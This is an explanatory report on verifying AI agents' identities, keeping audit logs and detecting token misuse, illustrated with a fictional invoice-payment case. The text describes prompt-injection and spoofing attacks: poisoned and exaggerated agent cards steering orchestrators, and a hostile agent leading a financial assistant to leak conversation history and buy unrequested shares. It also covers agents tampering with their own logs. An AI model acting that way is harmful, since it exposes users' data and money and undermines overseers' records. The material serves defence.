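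Businesses that want their agents to work together need good evidence of each agent's identity. Many proposals for providing it build on Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Under A2A, an agent's operator writes and publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, internet address and login requirements. An orchestrator reads the cards of several agents and chooses one agent for the task. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party verifies the contents of the card.

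An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker's server. An attacker can also win tasks by exaggerating an agent's abilities on its card. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* tested this by giving an orchestrator four agents to choose from, including a currency converter and a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and the one to always pick. Asked to convert one pound to dollars, the orchestrator's model identified the currency converter as the direct match but chose the rogue agent anyway. The test used a single question, so it doesn't show how often the trick works. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a related attack in which the card contains hidden instructions for the orchestrator's model.

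#### Signed agent cards

A signature makes it possible to detect a copied or altered card. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how version 1.0 of the protocol handles this:

1. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's name and usually a web address for the matching public key.
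3. The orchestrator fetches the card and puts it into the same standard form.
4. It obtains the public key and checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the content.
5. It decides separately whether to trust the organization that owns the key.

An attacker who replaces an agent's card can sign the new one and include the address of their own public key, and the signature will be valid. The orchestrator therefore needs a list of accepted keys or organizations from a source other than the card.

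Dana's company could easily write such a list for its own agents. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy one to cover agents run by strangers. Otsuka and colleagues say Singapore's cybersecurity agency already tells organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents. A registry's reliability depends on how well it checks agents before listing them, as Moltbook's 1.5 million registrations showed.

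Signing is also optional, which *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) identified as a weakness. In AG2, a set of tools for building agents, signing and verification are separate options, both off by default, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. A publisher's signature on its card gives no protection if the orchestrator doesn't check it.

#### How many cards there are, and what they contain

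Public use of A2A is still small. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. The search could not detect agents on private company networks, and the study doesn't count how many of the cards were signed.

Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, included the claim that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The evidence of danger therefore comes mostly from demonstrations, although attackers may take more interest as agents multiply.

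Because a signed card can still contain lies or hidden instructions, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, which examines a card before the orchestrator uses it. It checks the format, looks for warning signs such as disguised characters, and asks a separate language model to judge the text. The researchers tested nine models in the last role. These are the results for three of them on the 310 real cards, counting suspicious and malicious cards together as untrustworthy:

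| Model | Untrustworthy cards found, out of 28 | Harmless cards wrongly flagged, out of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, catching 97.0% of 600 altered cards and wrongly flagging one of 60 originals. More than a third of its warnings were false in the test on unaltered cards, which is a better guide to daily use. The model took about four and a half seconds per card, which is acceptable when a company first considers an agent but too slow to repeat before every call. The tests didn't measure how many of the altered cards would have misled a working orchestrator.

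#### Controlling who may contact an agent

SAGA, a research design, adds control over which agents may contact each other. Zhou and Zhang note that it separates permission to make contact from authorization of the requests that follow. A connection works roughly like this:

1. A user registers an agent with a central provider and sets rules for which other agents may contact it.
2. Another agent asks the provider for access. If the rules allow it, the provider supplies a one-time key.
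3. The two agents use that key to establish a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token limited to a certain time and number of requests.
4. The receiving agent checks the token on every later request.

SAGA reports minimal overhead in tests with agents in different parts of the world. Dana's company could use such a system to let only the orchestrator contact the payments agent. An unknown agent with an impressive card would not get past step 2. The drawback is that everyone depends on the provider, which can refuse an agent or be hacked.

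#### When the agent is genuine but hostile

In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, demonstrated an attack that identity checks would not stop. A financial assistant used A2A to ask a research assistant for market news. An attacker controlled the research assistant, which sent the financial assistant several extra messages before returning the news. In one trial, the financial assistant responded to these messages by revealing the user's earlier conversation and a list of its own tools. In another, it responded by buying ten shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

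Unit 42 had seen no real attacks of this kind. It recommends signed cards to prevent impersonation but accepts that they can't stop an attacker from taking over a trusted agent. Its main recommended defence is for the user to confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, such as a push notification. For Dana's company, the payment system's limits would serve the same purpose, because they apply no matter which agent sends the request.

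### A false tool server

An orchestrator's model usually chooses tools by their names and descriptions, so an attacker can offer a tool that resembles a genuine one. Suppose an employee connects Dana's assistant to a new tool server that also has a tool called "read invoice". If the model picks the wrong tool, it may send an invoice's contents to the attacker. Audience restriction would keep the false server from using its token at the genuine server, but it would not protect the information in the request.

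A genuine server can also become dangerous after its approval, for example if its owner sells it or an intruder rewrites a tool's description. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol that addresses both problems:

1. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, version and required permissions.
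2. The orchestrator checks the signature with the public key of a provider it already trusts.
3. The user approves that version, and the orchestrator keeps a record of it.
4. Before later uses, the orchestrator compares the current definition with the record. If the definition has changed, the user has to approve it again.

A fake "read invoice" tool would fail at step 2, and a secret change to the real tool's description would fail at step 4. But the signature covers only the tool's definition, so the provider could still alter the program behind it to copy every invoice. A signed description may also contain misleading text, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found that eight of their ten kinds of agent card manipulation apply directly to the Model Context Protocol. A company still needs to choose its tool providers carefully and limit what data each tool receives.

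### What signatures prove and what attestation adds

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. Linking the key to a particular company takes a trusted list or registry. *Attestation* adds signed evidence of what software is running. In its stronger forms, the evidence comes from a security chip or a protected part of the processor.

| Question about the payments agent | Signature | Attestation |
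|---|---|---|
| Does the sender control the expected key? | Yes | Yes, and it can show that the key is inside particular hardware |
| Which program is running? | No | Yes, if the measurement covers the program |
| Which model is running? | No | Only if the measurement covers the model |
| Has anyone altered its instructions? | Only if the signature covers them | Only for instructions that the measurement includes, not for text the agent reads later |
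| Will it behave as intended? | No | No |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes putting both kinds of evidence into the tokens agents already use. OpenID Connect is a widely used login standard built on OAuth. An OIDC-A token has to name the agent's type, model, provider and running copy. The last entry would distinguish two running copies of the payments agent.

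The token can also list each delegation. The receiver checks that the steps are in order, that it trusts each issuer, that the recipient of one step is the giver in the next, and that the permissions never grow. For attestation, the process is as follows:

1. The receiver sends a random number that it has not used before.
2. The agent's platform measures the software by calculating a fingerprint of it, then signs the fingerprint and the random number.
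3. The receiver checks the signature with a public key it trusts, such as one from the chip's manufacturer.
4. It checks the random number and the time, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
5. It compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

OIDC-A recommends attestation but doesn't require it. Without attestation, the model name in the token is only the issuer's claim. Despite its name and version number, OIDC-A is one author's proposal, not a finished standard.

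Attestation works best when the receiver knows exactly which software to expect. The payment system at Dana's company could accept only approved versions of the payments agent, which would stop an intruder from substituting a modified one. The language model is harder to attest because another company hosts it. The orchestrator's fingerprint doesn't cover the model that answers its calls, so the model's host would have to supply its own attestation.

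Otsuka and colleagues describe a research framework that includes the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity, so any change to them invalidates that identity. Someone would therefore have to issue a new identity after each routine update. The check would not detect a prompt injection, which changes neither the model nor the program, so the assistant would have the same fingerprint before and after it read the fraudulent €1,900 invoice.

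Attestation therefore defends well against substituted software but poorly against a misled agent. It also poses a privacy risk, because the evidence can reveal details of the agent owner's systems.

### An agent visiting a website

Inside a company, an administrator can register every agent and refuse the rest. An online shop doesn't control the agents that visit it or the customers who send them. NIST warns that such businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially if the customer has given the agent their password. The shop then sees a correct login and perhaps an ordinary browser, and its records show only the customer.

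The usual clues are weak. A program can send any browser name it likes, and many unrelated programs may share an internet address. *Web Bot Auth*, a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces these clues with a signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs details that include the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
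3. It sends the signature along with the address of the operator's public key.
4. The site, or a security company working for it, obtains the key and checks the signature and the time.
5. The site decides whether to admit agents from that operator, and what they may do.

Another program can't convincingly claim to be the operator's agent without the operator's private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025, using the web standard that Web Bot Auth builds on. However, the signature identifies the operator, not the customer, and doesn't prove that the customer wanted the agent to make the request. A missing signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent the request, since a person's browser doesn't send one and a dishonest agent can leave it out.

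Payments need more evidence. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to help shops recognize approved shopping agents, and can pass on information about the customer. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues warn that an agent can produce a valid signature after its owner has lost the authority to spend, or for details that differ from those a person approved.

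The company ChainIT is developing a system that ties each approval to an exact transaction, much as the research design SUDP limits an approval to one operation. The system calculates a fingerprint of the transaction's details, including the payer, recipient, amount and currency, and the payment fails if any of them changes. The payment also needs a credential that works only once.

NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators for ordinary logins, linked to a user's identity. That work is at an early stage, so many customers who want an agent to use their accounts will probably keep sharing their passwords with it.

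### Should agents have to identify themselves?

The case for compulsory identification is that websites can't set sensible rules for agents they can't recognize. A shop might let agents compare prices but ask the customer to confirm a purchase, and a ticket seller might limit how many concert tickets one operator's agents can buy. If an order was wrong, the shop could check its records to see whether the customer or an agent had placed it. Identification would also make it harder for a few people with many agents to pass for a crowd, as long as someone linked the agents to their owners.

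One objection to signatures is that they can compromise privacy, because a personal agent with its own key would be recognizable on every site it visited, much like a browser with a tracking cookie. If a large operator uses the same key for millions of customers, the signature reveals little about any of them. Nagabhushanaradhya acknowledges the same privacy risk for the identity claims in OIDC-A.

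Identifying agents also makes it easier to exclude them. A site could refuse all agents, or admit only those of its business partners. This would be a particular problem for someone with a disability who relies on an agent to use websites that are difficult to operate by hand.

A related worry is that a few companies would decide which agents count as legitimate. Anyone can create a key for Web Bot Auth, but a key is of little use if the main security services don't accept it. Cloudflare, which helped develop the proposal, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and card networks have similar power over payments. A small developer could follow the standard and still have its agent blocked from much of the web.

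Otsuka and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which can reduce the privacy problem by letting an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential. The proofs can also keep sites from linking one visit to another, but they may make it harder for a site to ban a particular agent that has misbehaved. They also don't remove gatekeepers, because someone still decides who gets a credential.

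The most practical objection to requiring agents to identify themselves is that mainly honest developers would comply. An agent that uses a customer's browser and password can avoid disclosing that it is an agent, and if sites block the agents that identify themselves, even well-meaning developers have a reason to hide theirs. The case for a requirement is therefore strongest for payments and account changes, where the service can refuse to act without a separate agent credential. It is much weaker for reading public pages, where the harm is usually smaller and people can normally browse without giving their names. NIST expects credential sharing and impersonation to continue unless the secure method is also the easy one, so sites that want agents to identify themselves will have to give developers a benefit for doing so.

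## What to record so that every action can be traced to an identity

Signatures and delegation tokens show who is making a request at the moment the receiver checks them. If a dispute arises weeks later, after the tokens have expired and the running copy of the agent is gone, the company depends on its logs. Booth and colleagues leave open the question of how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny them. Ordinary logs can provide most of the evidence if they contain the right fields and an investigator can connect one log to the next.

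### Four sources of records

No single log covers the whole identity chain, so a company needs records from four places:

| Source | What it shows | Fields to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Who logged in, and who received which token | User, agent, token issuer, audience, scope, fingerprints of the old and new tokens, delegation path, source address, decision, time |
| Model API | Which credential ran the model | Credential identifier, request number, model, source address, time |
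| Orchestrator and its tool calls | Which task led to the action | User, agent, agent version, parent task, tool, arguments or their hash, model request number, approvals, time |
| Cloud audit log, with the logs of business systems such as payments | What actually happened | Principal, credential fingerprint, delegation path, source address, resource, action, decision, time |

The user field should hold a permanent account number. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends joining records on its user ID rather than an email address, because the ID stays the same when someone's address changes. The record should include the agent's version because developers may change its model, instructions or tools before anyone investigates. The delegation path comes from the token's actor claims, and the parent task is the task that led to the current one. The decision is whether the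 system allowed or refused the request.

A log should never contain a working key or token, because anyone who can read the log could use that credential. The log can instead record the key's ID number or a *fingerprint*, a short code calculated from the credential with a one-way function like the one in a macaroon. The same token always gives the same fingerprint.

Programmers call such a code a hash, and the log can store a hash of a tool call's arguments too. But arguments are easier to guess than tokens. A payment of up to €10,000 has only a million possible values in cents, and a computer can try them all within seconds. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that the log's readers don't have.

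### Joining the records

A *trace identifier* is a random number that the first program to handle a request creates and every later program copies into its own log. Searching all the logs for that number should find every entry for the task. But a program can send any number as the trace identifier. A fingerprint is better evidence because the receiver calculates it from the credential it received. If the payment system and the identity provider logged the same fingerprint, they handled the same token.

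In its log of model calls, Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates what it records from what the caller supplies. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, AWS fills in every field, including the role that made the call, except "request metadata". The caller can put a trace identifier in that field, so an investigator should treat its contents as the caller's claim.

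When a user takes on one cloud role and then another, it can be hard to tell who made the final call. AWS has a field called source identity that addresses this. The security company Red Canary showed that the field's value carries over from one role to the next, so the last call could be traced to the user without matching access keys along the way. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, also records when temporary credentials are issued for a role, and AWS notes that this record can connect later calls to the outside login that began the session.

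The investigator also has to put the records in order. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that events appear in no specific order, and Anthropic's export can deliver the same record twice after a failed attempt. Sorting by time fixes the order if the systems' clocks agree, and keeping only one record per record number removes the duplicates.

### Tracing a disputed payment

Suppose Dana's manager, Marco, may pay invoices of up to €10,000 through the assistant. One afternoon the company pays €9,400 on invoice 2207, and a week later the finance team finds that nobody ordered the goods. Dana had asked the assistant about that invoice three minutes before the payment, so suspicion falls on her. The investigator finds four log lines, shown here with the latest first:

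| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:31 | Payment system | Paid €9,400 on invoice 2207; actor: payments agent, version 1.8; token c41d; trace 7f3a |
| 14:06:29 | Identity provider | Issued token c41d in exchange for token 52be; user: Marco; path: orchestrator, payments agent; audience: payment system |
| 14:06:24 | Orchestrator, version 3.2 | Task 88 for Marco; trace 7f3a; model request 519; Marco approved €9,400 on invoice 2207 at 14:06:20; sent token 52be to the payments agent |
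| 14:06:12 | Model API | Request 519 from the orchestrator's service account |

1. The investigator starts with the payment, which nobody disputes, and notes the token's fingerprint, c41d.
2. The identity provider's record of c41d names Marco as the user and shows that the token came from an earlier one, 52be.
3. The orchestrator sent 52be while working on Marco's task 88, after he had approved the payment. The trace identifier leads to the same task, which confirms the link.
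4. Task 88 includes model request 519, and the model API's record shows that this request came from the orchestrator's own account.

Dana's question belongs to a different task, and the identity provider issued no payment token for it. The payment used Marco's authority. The four lines don't prove that Marco was at his keyboard or understood what he was approving. The device and address in his login record would help show whether he was there, and a copy of the approval screen would help show whether he understood.

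#### The same payment with a shared API key

Suppose the payments agent, a monthly reporting script and a test program all use the same fixed API key to access the payment system.

| Source | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| Payment system | Paid €9,400 on invoice 2207; API key K7 |
| Identity provider | Nothing, because a fixed key needs no token exchange |
| Orchestrator | Marco's task 88, and Dana's question three minutes earlier |
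| Model API | Request 519, as before |

The trace fails at the first step because any of the three programs that hold key K7 could have made the payment, as could anyone who copied the key from one of them. Marco's task is the most likely source, since the orchestrator started the payments agent seven seconds before the payment, but the payment system's record doesn't connect the two. If Marco denied it, the company could not rule out the test program or a thief. The source address might narrow the possibilities, but not if all three programs reach the payment system through the same gateway.

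Sending the trace identifier along with the key would help only a little, because anyone with the key can send any identifier. Giving each program its own key would identify the program but not Marco. The link to him would still depend entirely on the orchestrator's log.

### What providers record by default

Many useful records don't exist until someone switches them on. Anthropic's main audit record for customers is its Activity Feed. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* explains that recording begins when the customer enables it and that the customer can't recover earlier activity. For an action taken with an API key, the feed records the key's ID, the source address and the name of the calling software. It leaves out the prompts and responses of programs that use API keys, and in March 2026 Anthropic stated that the feed did not log model calls at all.

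OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a similar record, which an organization's owner must also switch on. The record covers changes to users, keys, service accounts and settings, not requests to the model. OpenAI doesn't guarantee how long it will keep these records and advises customers who need them to export copies. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists a source address for actions in a login session but not for actions taken with an API key, where an address would help most.

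OpenAI's *Usage* gives totals for model use by project, user, key or model, for periods as short as one minute. A total could show that a key was used at 14:06 but not which request led to the payment. OpenAI has a separate setting for saving data from individual API calls. Without such a record, the company has to write the model API line itself, for example in a gateway between the orchestrator and the model.

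Hosted assistants have separate logs of employees' use. In December 2025, OpenAI moved the records of ChatGPT's business customers to log files that can't be altered, where entries appear after a delay of minutes. Mistral AI's *Audit logs* documentation describes logs that are on by default for Enterprise customers and record the user or API key behind each action.

AWS keeps a 90-day history of *management events*, which are mostly changes to settings, from the day an account opens. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes this history as immutable. The history excludes *data events*, such as reading a file, which AWS records only if the customer switches on logging and pays for it. It isn't obvious which type an AI call belongs to. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes an ordinary model call as a management event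 but a call to an agent as a data event. AWS also classes tool calls through its agent gateway as data events.

| Record | On by default | Kept for | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: logins, administrative changes and other platform activity | No | 6 years | Up to 1 minute |
| OpenAI API: administrative changes | No | No fixed period | Unspecified |
| AWS: management events | Yes | 90 days | About 5 minutes |
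| AWS: data events | No | As long as the customer stores them | About 5 minutes |
| AWS: prompts and responses | No | As long as the customer stores them | Unspecified |

Bedrock has a second address for model calls, "bedrock-mantle". AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as data events, and AWS's log of prompts and responses doesn't cover that address. If a developer moved the assistant from the usual address to this one, its model calls could disappear from both logs even though no logging setting had changed.

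CloudTrail's log files arrive after an average of five minutes, but AWS does not guarantee this. The delay is short enough for settling a dispute, but an agent that found a secret on GitHub was already copying data within five minutes.

Ninety days can be too short a time to keep identity fields. The intruder at Salesloft was active on GitHub from March 2025, but a 90-day history checked on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the stolen tokens, would have gone back only to 22 May. A company would do better to keep these fields for at least a year.

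Some records are also easy to misread. An entry in Anthropic's feed that names a user can come from a process that Anthropic runs on the user's behalf, and a "viewed" entry means only that an app loaded a chat, perhaps in the background. When the proxy for a Claude Code agent exchanges an identity token for cloud credentials, Anthropic records the exchange in the feed but keeps the details of later requests in a separate log of the proxy's network events. An investigator who counted only the exchanges would underestimate how often the agent used its cloud access.

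### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A company with several providers needs the same field names in every log. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how a request moves through software. The full record is called a trace, and each timed step in it is a span. The database company Greptime (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's older conventions had spans for web requests and database calls but none for calling an agent.

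OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fills that gap. It defines operations for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool, with fields for the conversation, the model, and the agent's ID, name and version. These fields are a good basis for the orchestrator's log, but none of the required or recommended fields for calling an agent identifies the user, the credential or the delegation path, so Dana's company would have to add those itself.

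Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If the company kept one in ten, the trace of a disputed payment would have a 90% chance of being missing. Actions that move money or read secrets therefore need a complete log.

The field names may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. Recording the conventions' version with each log entry will make older entries easier to interpret if the names change.

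### Storing prompts without creating a new risk

The text an agent read is often the best evidence of why it acted. If a hidden instruction in invoice 2207 had led the assistant to propose the payment, the identity fields would be the same as in the example. But stored prompts also include whatever people type, including health details, complaints about colleagues and pasted passwords. An intruder could search them for credentials, as the thief in the Drift case did with support records.

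Logging defaults mostly favour privacy. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out unless a developer opts in, and AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* says that request and response contents are removed from its tool gateway's records. Secrets can still get into the logs in other ways. AWS warns that CloudTrail copies the metadata on a bedrock-mantle call exactly as the caller wrote it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The main one holds the identity fields and a keyed hash of each prompt and document for a year or more. The other holds the encrypted text for perhaps 30 days, and an investigator needs a second person's approval to open it. The company should also log each time someone reads the text, as Anthropic does for queries to its compliance records.

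Once the text has expired, the hash can still show whether the copy of invoice 2207 in the invoice system is the one the assistant read, but it can't be used to recover Marco's message. A company that usually discovers false invoices at the end of a quarter should keep the text behind its payments for longer than 30 days. Software can remove anything that looks like a key before storage, but the flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action showed that a slightly altered key can get past such a filter.

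### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The orchestrator writes its own log, so an intruder who controls the orchestrator can leave out a payment or attribute one to Dana. An agent with a file-writing tool might also change the log, even without an attacker. The orchestrator should be able to add records but not edit them, and it should send them immediately to a separate account that the assistant's cloud role can't reach.

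A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. Each record *r*ₙ gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone changes the third of 100 records, *h*₃ and the 97 codes after it no longer match. An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every code, so the company should copy the latest code to another system every few minutes. A hash chain can't detect a record that was false from the start. To find one, the investigator has to compare the orchestrator's log with the identity provider's and payment system's logs, which the orchestrator can't write to.

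An intruder may also try to switch logging off. AWS lets customers stop or delete their own long-term copy of the CloudTrail log, although the 90-day history continues. That history excludes data events, which include agent and tool calls, so anyone who can stop or delete the long-term copy could end the recording of those calls. The assistant's cloud role should not have that permission. OpenAI's audit log is harder to stop because, once it is on, an owner has to ask OpenAI's support staff to change it.

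Some agents log a reason for each action, such as "Marco wants all overdue invoices paid". The same model chooses the action and writes the reason, so a hidden instruction can influence both. The reason may also be wrong without an attack. Otsuka and colleagues list checking an agent's intent as one of five gaps that no current technology closes. The log should label the reason as the agent's own statement. Marco's message and approval are better evidence of what he wanted.

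### Testing whether the records are good enough

A company can find out how well its logs work by tracing a random sample of actions:

1. Pick actions at random from the systems that carried them out, such as the payment system and the secret store. A sample from the orchestrator's log would miss anything the orchestrator failed to record.
2. Give them to someone who didn't build the assistant, with a limit of, say, 30 minutes for each.
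3. Count an action as traced only if that person can name the human responsible and produce a matching record for every hop. For a scheduled job with no user, the human responsible is the agent's owner in the inventory.
4. Divide the number of traced actions by the number picked.

If the investigator traces 93 of 100 actions, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%. A perfect score on a small sample doesn't show that every action can be traced. A company that could trace only 95% of its actions would still have about a one in 20 chance of tracing all of a sample of 60. Payments and secrets need separate samples, because if 1% of all actions are payments, a general sample of 100 will contain only one on average.

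If a trace needs three joins and each works 97% of the time, the investigator will be able to trace only about 91% of actions. It helps to record where each failed trace stopped, because many may stop at the same place, such as a key that several programs share.

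## Detecting stolen tokens, impersonation and privilege escalation

The investigator who traced invoice 2207 knew which payment to examine, but a company trying to catch misuse as it happens has to pick a few suspicious records out of thousands. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* notes that almost all the records in a cloud log are harmless and come from valid identities. A stolen token also belongs to a valid identity, so the company has to look for signs of theft in how someone uses the token.

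### Signals for each kind of misuse

Any of these signals can have an innocent cause, so each first response is one that the company can undo.

#### Token misuse

| Signal | Record needed | Likely innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network or client program | Source address and client name for each use | Travel, a software update or a move to another cloud region | Require a fresh login or workload check |
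| Use after the task ended | Task's end time and later uses of the token | A delayed retry | Refuse the call and ask the agent's owner |
| One token in two places | Token fingerprint and source addresses | A gateway with several outgoing addresses | Stop accepting the token and make the program request another |
| Sudden model spending | Hourly use of each credential | A month-end job or an agent stuck in a loop | Lower the credential's spending cap |

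Intruders can disguise their IP addresses. OAuthSentry, a reference site on the abuse of OAuth applications, describes attackers who route traffic through home internet connections in the same neighbourhoods as legitimate users. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who changed address for every request, which defeats rules that group requests by address. Grouping by credential works better, because few programs have a good reason to use one credential from dozens of addresses within minutes.

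A jump in spending can expose someone who steals a key to run models for free, but only if the owner has set an alert. In a 2026 study of leaked AWS keys, Truffle Security found a budget alert on only 262 accounts, or 9.5% of those whose budgets it could read. Brucato and Clark also recommend watching for calls to models that nobody in the account uses. The intruder they described called nine models after checking that prompt and response logging was off.

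#### Impersonation

| Signal | Record needed | Likely innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's identity without its usual workload | Identity provider's log and the platform's list of running programs | A developer testing under the agent's identity | Issue no new tokens to that identity |
| An unknown signing key | Key's name and the list of approved keys | The publisher has replaced its key | Reject the agent card or tool and ask the publisher through a known contact |
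| A broken delegation path | Every token exchange behind the request | A log record that arrives late | Hold the action until the record arrives |

An impostor may also give itself away by what it does. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes software that collects harmless activity for each identity and represents it as points, with similar behaviour close together. Each identity then has a centre *μ* and a radius *R*. New activity at point *z* raises an alarm if

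‖*z* − *μ*‖ > *R*

or if the nearest centre belongs to a different identity. If a thief used the payments agent's credential to list cloud resources, for example, the activity might look more like an administrator's.

The 2025 flaw in Microsoft's handling of actor tokens let an attacker impersonate any user. OAuthSentry reports that requesting the forged token created no sign-in record, so it recommends searching later activity for records that combine the name of a Microsoft service with a real user's account.

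#### Privilege escalation

| Signal | Record needed | Likely innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New credential on a service account | Identity provider's record of changes | A scheduled replacement | Disable the new credential until the owner confirms it |
| Role change | Cloud audit log | A software release | Undo the change |
| First read of a secret store | Log of individual reads | A new feature | Suspend the role's access to the store |
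| Scope wider than the parent token's | Scopes of both tokens | A mistake in the exchange rules | Reject the token |

Several of these signals can appear within minutes. Brucato and Clark describe an intruder who, in November 2025, found working AWS credentials in public storage. The credentials allowed changes to a small cloud program that ran with an administrator's role. Eight minutes after stealing the credentials, the intruder had altered the program and used it to create a new key for an administrator.

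The intruder went on to use 19 principals (14 role sessions and five user accounts), so a detection rule applied to each principal separately would have covered only part of the attack. The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organization, including one numbered 123456789012. Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model made the number up. A company can set an alert for such attempts because its own software should have no reason to make them.

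Security teams often label events like these with numbers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which makes alerts from different products easier to compare. OAuthSentry lists the relevant techniques and the names of related events in Microsoft's logs:

| Technique | What the attacker does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| T1528, Steal Application Access Token | Gets a user to approve a malicious application | "Consent to application" |
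| T1550.001, Application Access Token | Uses a stolen token to reach other applications | A token request from an unexpected application |
| T1078.004, Cloud Accounts | Signs in with a valid account or replays its token | A sign-in from a new address or device |
| T1098.001, Additional Cloud Credentials | Adds a secret or certificate to an application | "Add service principal credentials" |
| T1098.003, Additional Cloud Roles | Gives an application more permissions | "Add app role assignment to service principal" |

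An intruder can also make an application trust an outside identity provider that the intruder controls. OAuthSentry warns that audits often miss this change because it adds no secret or certificate. A company that uses workload identity should therefore set an alert for any change to its list of trusted providers.

### Fixed rules and learned baselines

Some of these signals break a rule that should always hold. Dana's company could start with four such rules:

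- No token has a wider scope than the token it came from.
- The payments agent never pays without a token that names a user.
- The assistant's cloud role never creates credentials or changes roles.
- The payment system never accepts a token with another audience.

One violation is enough to raise an alarm, and the receiving system can often refuse the request immediately. If the alarm is false, the rule or the configuration is wrong, and someone can correct it.

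Rules can also cover a series of actions. Zhou and Zhang describe VIGIL, a research system that checks the order of an agent's tool calls and how values pass between them. The company could use such a rule to require that every payment follow an approval for the same amount. The check works only if the monitoring software detects every relevant call.

Other signals, such as a new address or a jump in spending, are suspicious only because they are unusual. To detect them, software needs a *baseline*, a statistical description of what a principal normally does. The nightly script that copies invoices has a simple baseline because its code fixes its steps, but the assistant might make three tool calls to write a summary and 40 to sort out a supplier's account for Dana. A new model version may also call the same tools in a different order, so an ordinary update can look like an intrusion.

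*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding tool names from detectors that had learned to use those names. When every name was hidden, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and another's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. For a version of the second detector trained with some names missing, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

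A company can keep a separate baseline for each kind of task and each model version, but each baseline then has less data. If the assistant does 600 tasks a month, four kinds of task and three versions leave an average of 50 tasks per baseline. Even if none of those 50 tasks read the secret store, the normal rate of such reads could plausibly be as high as 6%.

An agent's behaviour also can't show whether it is authorised. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an AI agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differs, so a detector that ignores the service's identity has to flag both or neither. Checking the register of approved agents is a better way to establish authorisation than comparing behaviour with a baseline.

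### Why most alerts can be false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Let *p* be the share of token uses that are malicious, *D* the share of malicious uses that the detector catches, and *F* the share of harmless uses that it flags. The share of alerts that are real, called *precision*, is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose Dana's company has 50,000 token uses a day and five are malicious:

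| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Reviewing 500 false alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, more than ten full-time analysts could do. Catching every malicious use would barely help, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help even if the detector then missed one malicious use in five.

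Missing some malicious uses matters less when an intruder makes several requests. If all five uses belong to one intrusion and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a thief who fools the detector once can often do it again the same way.

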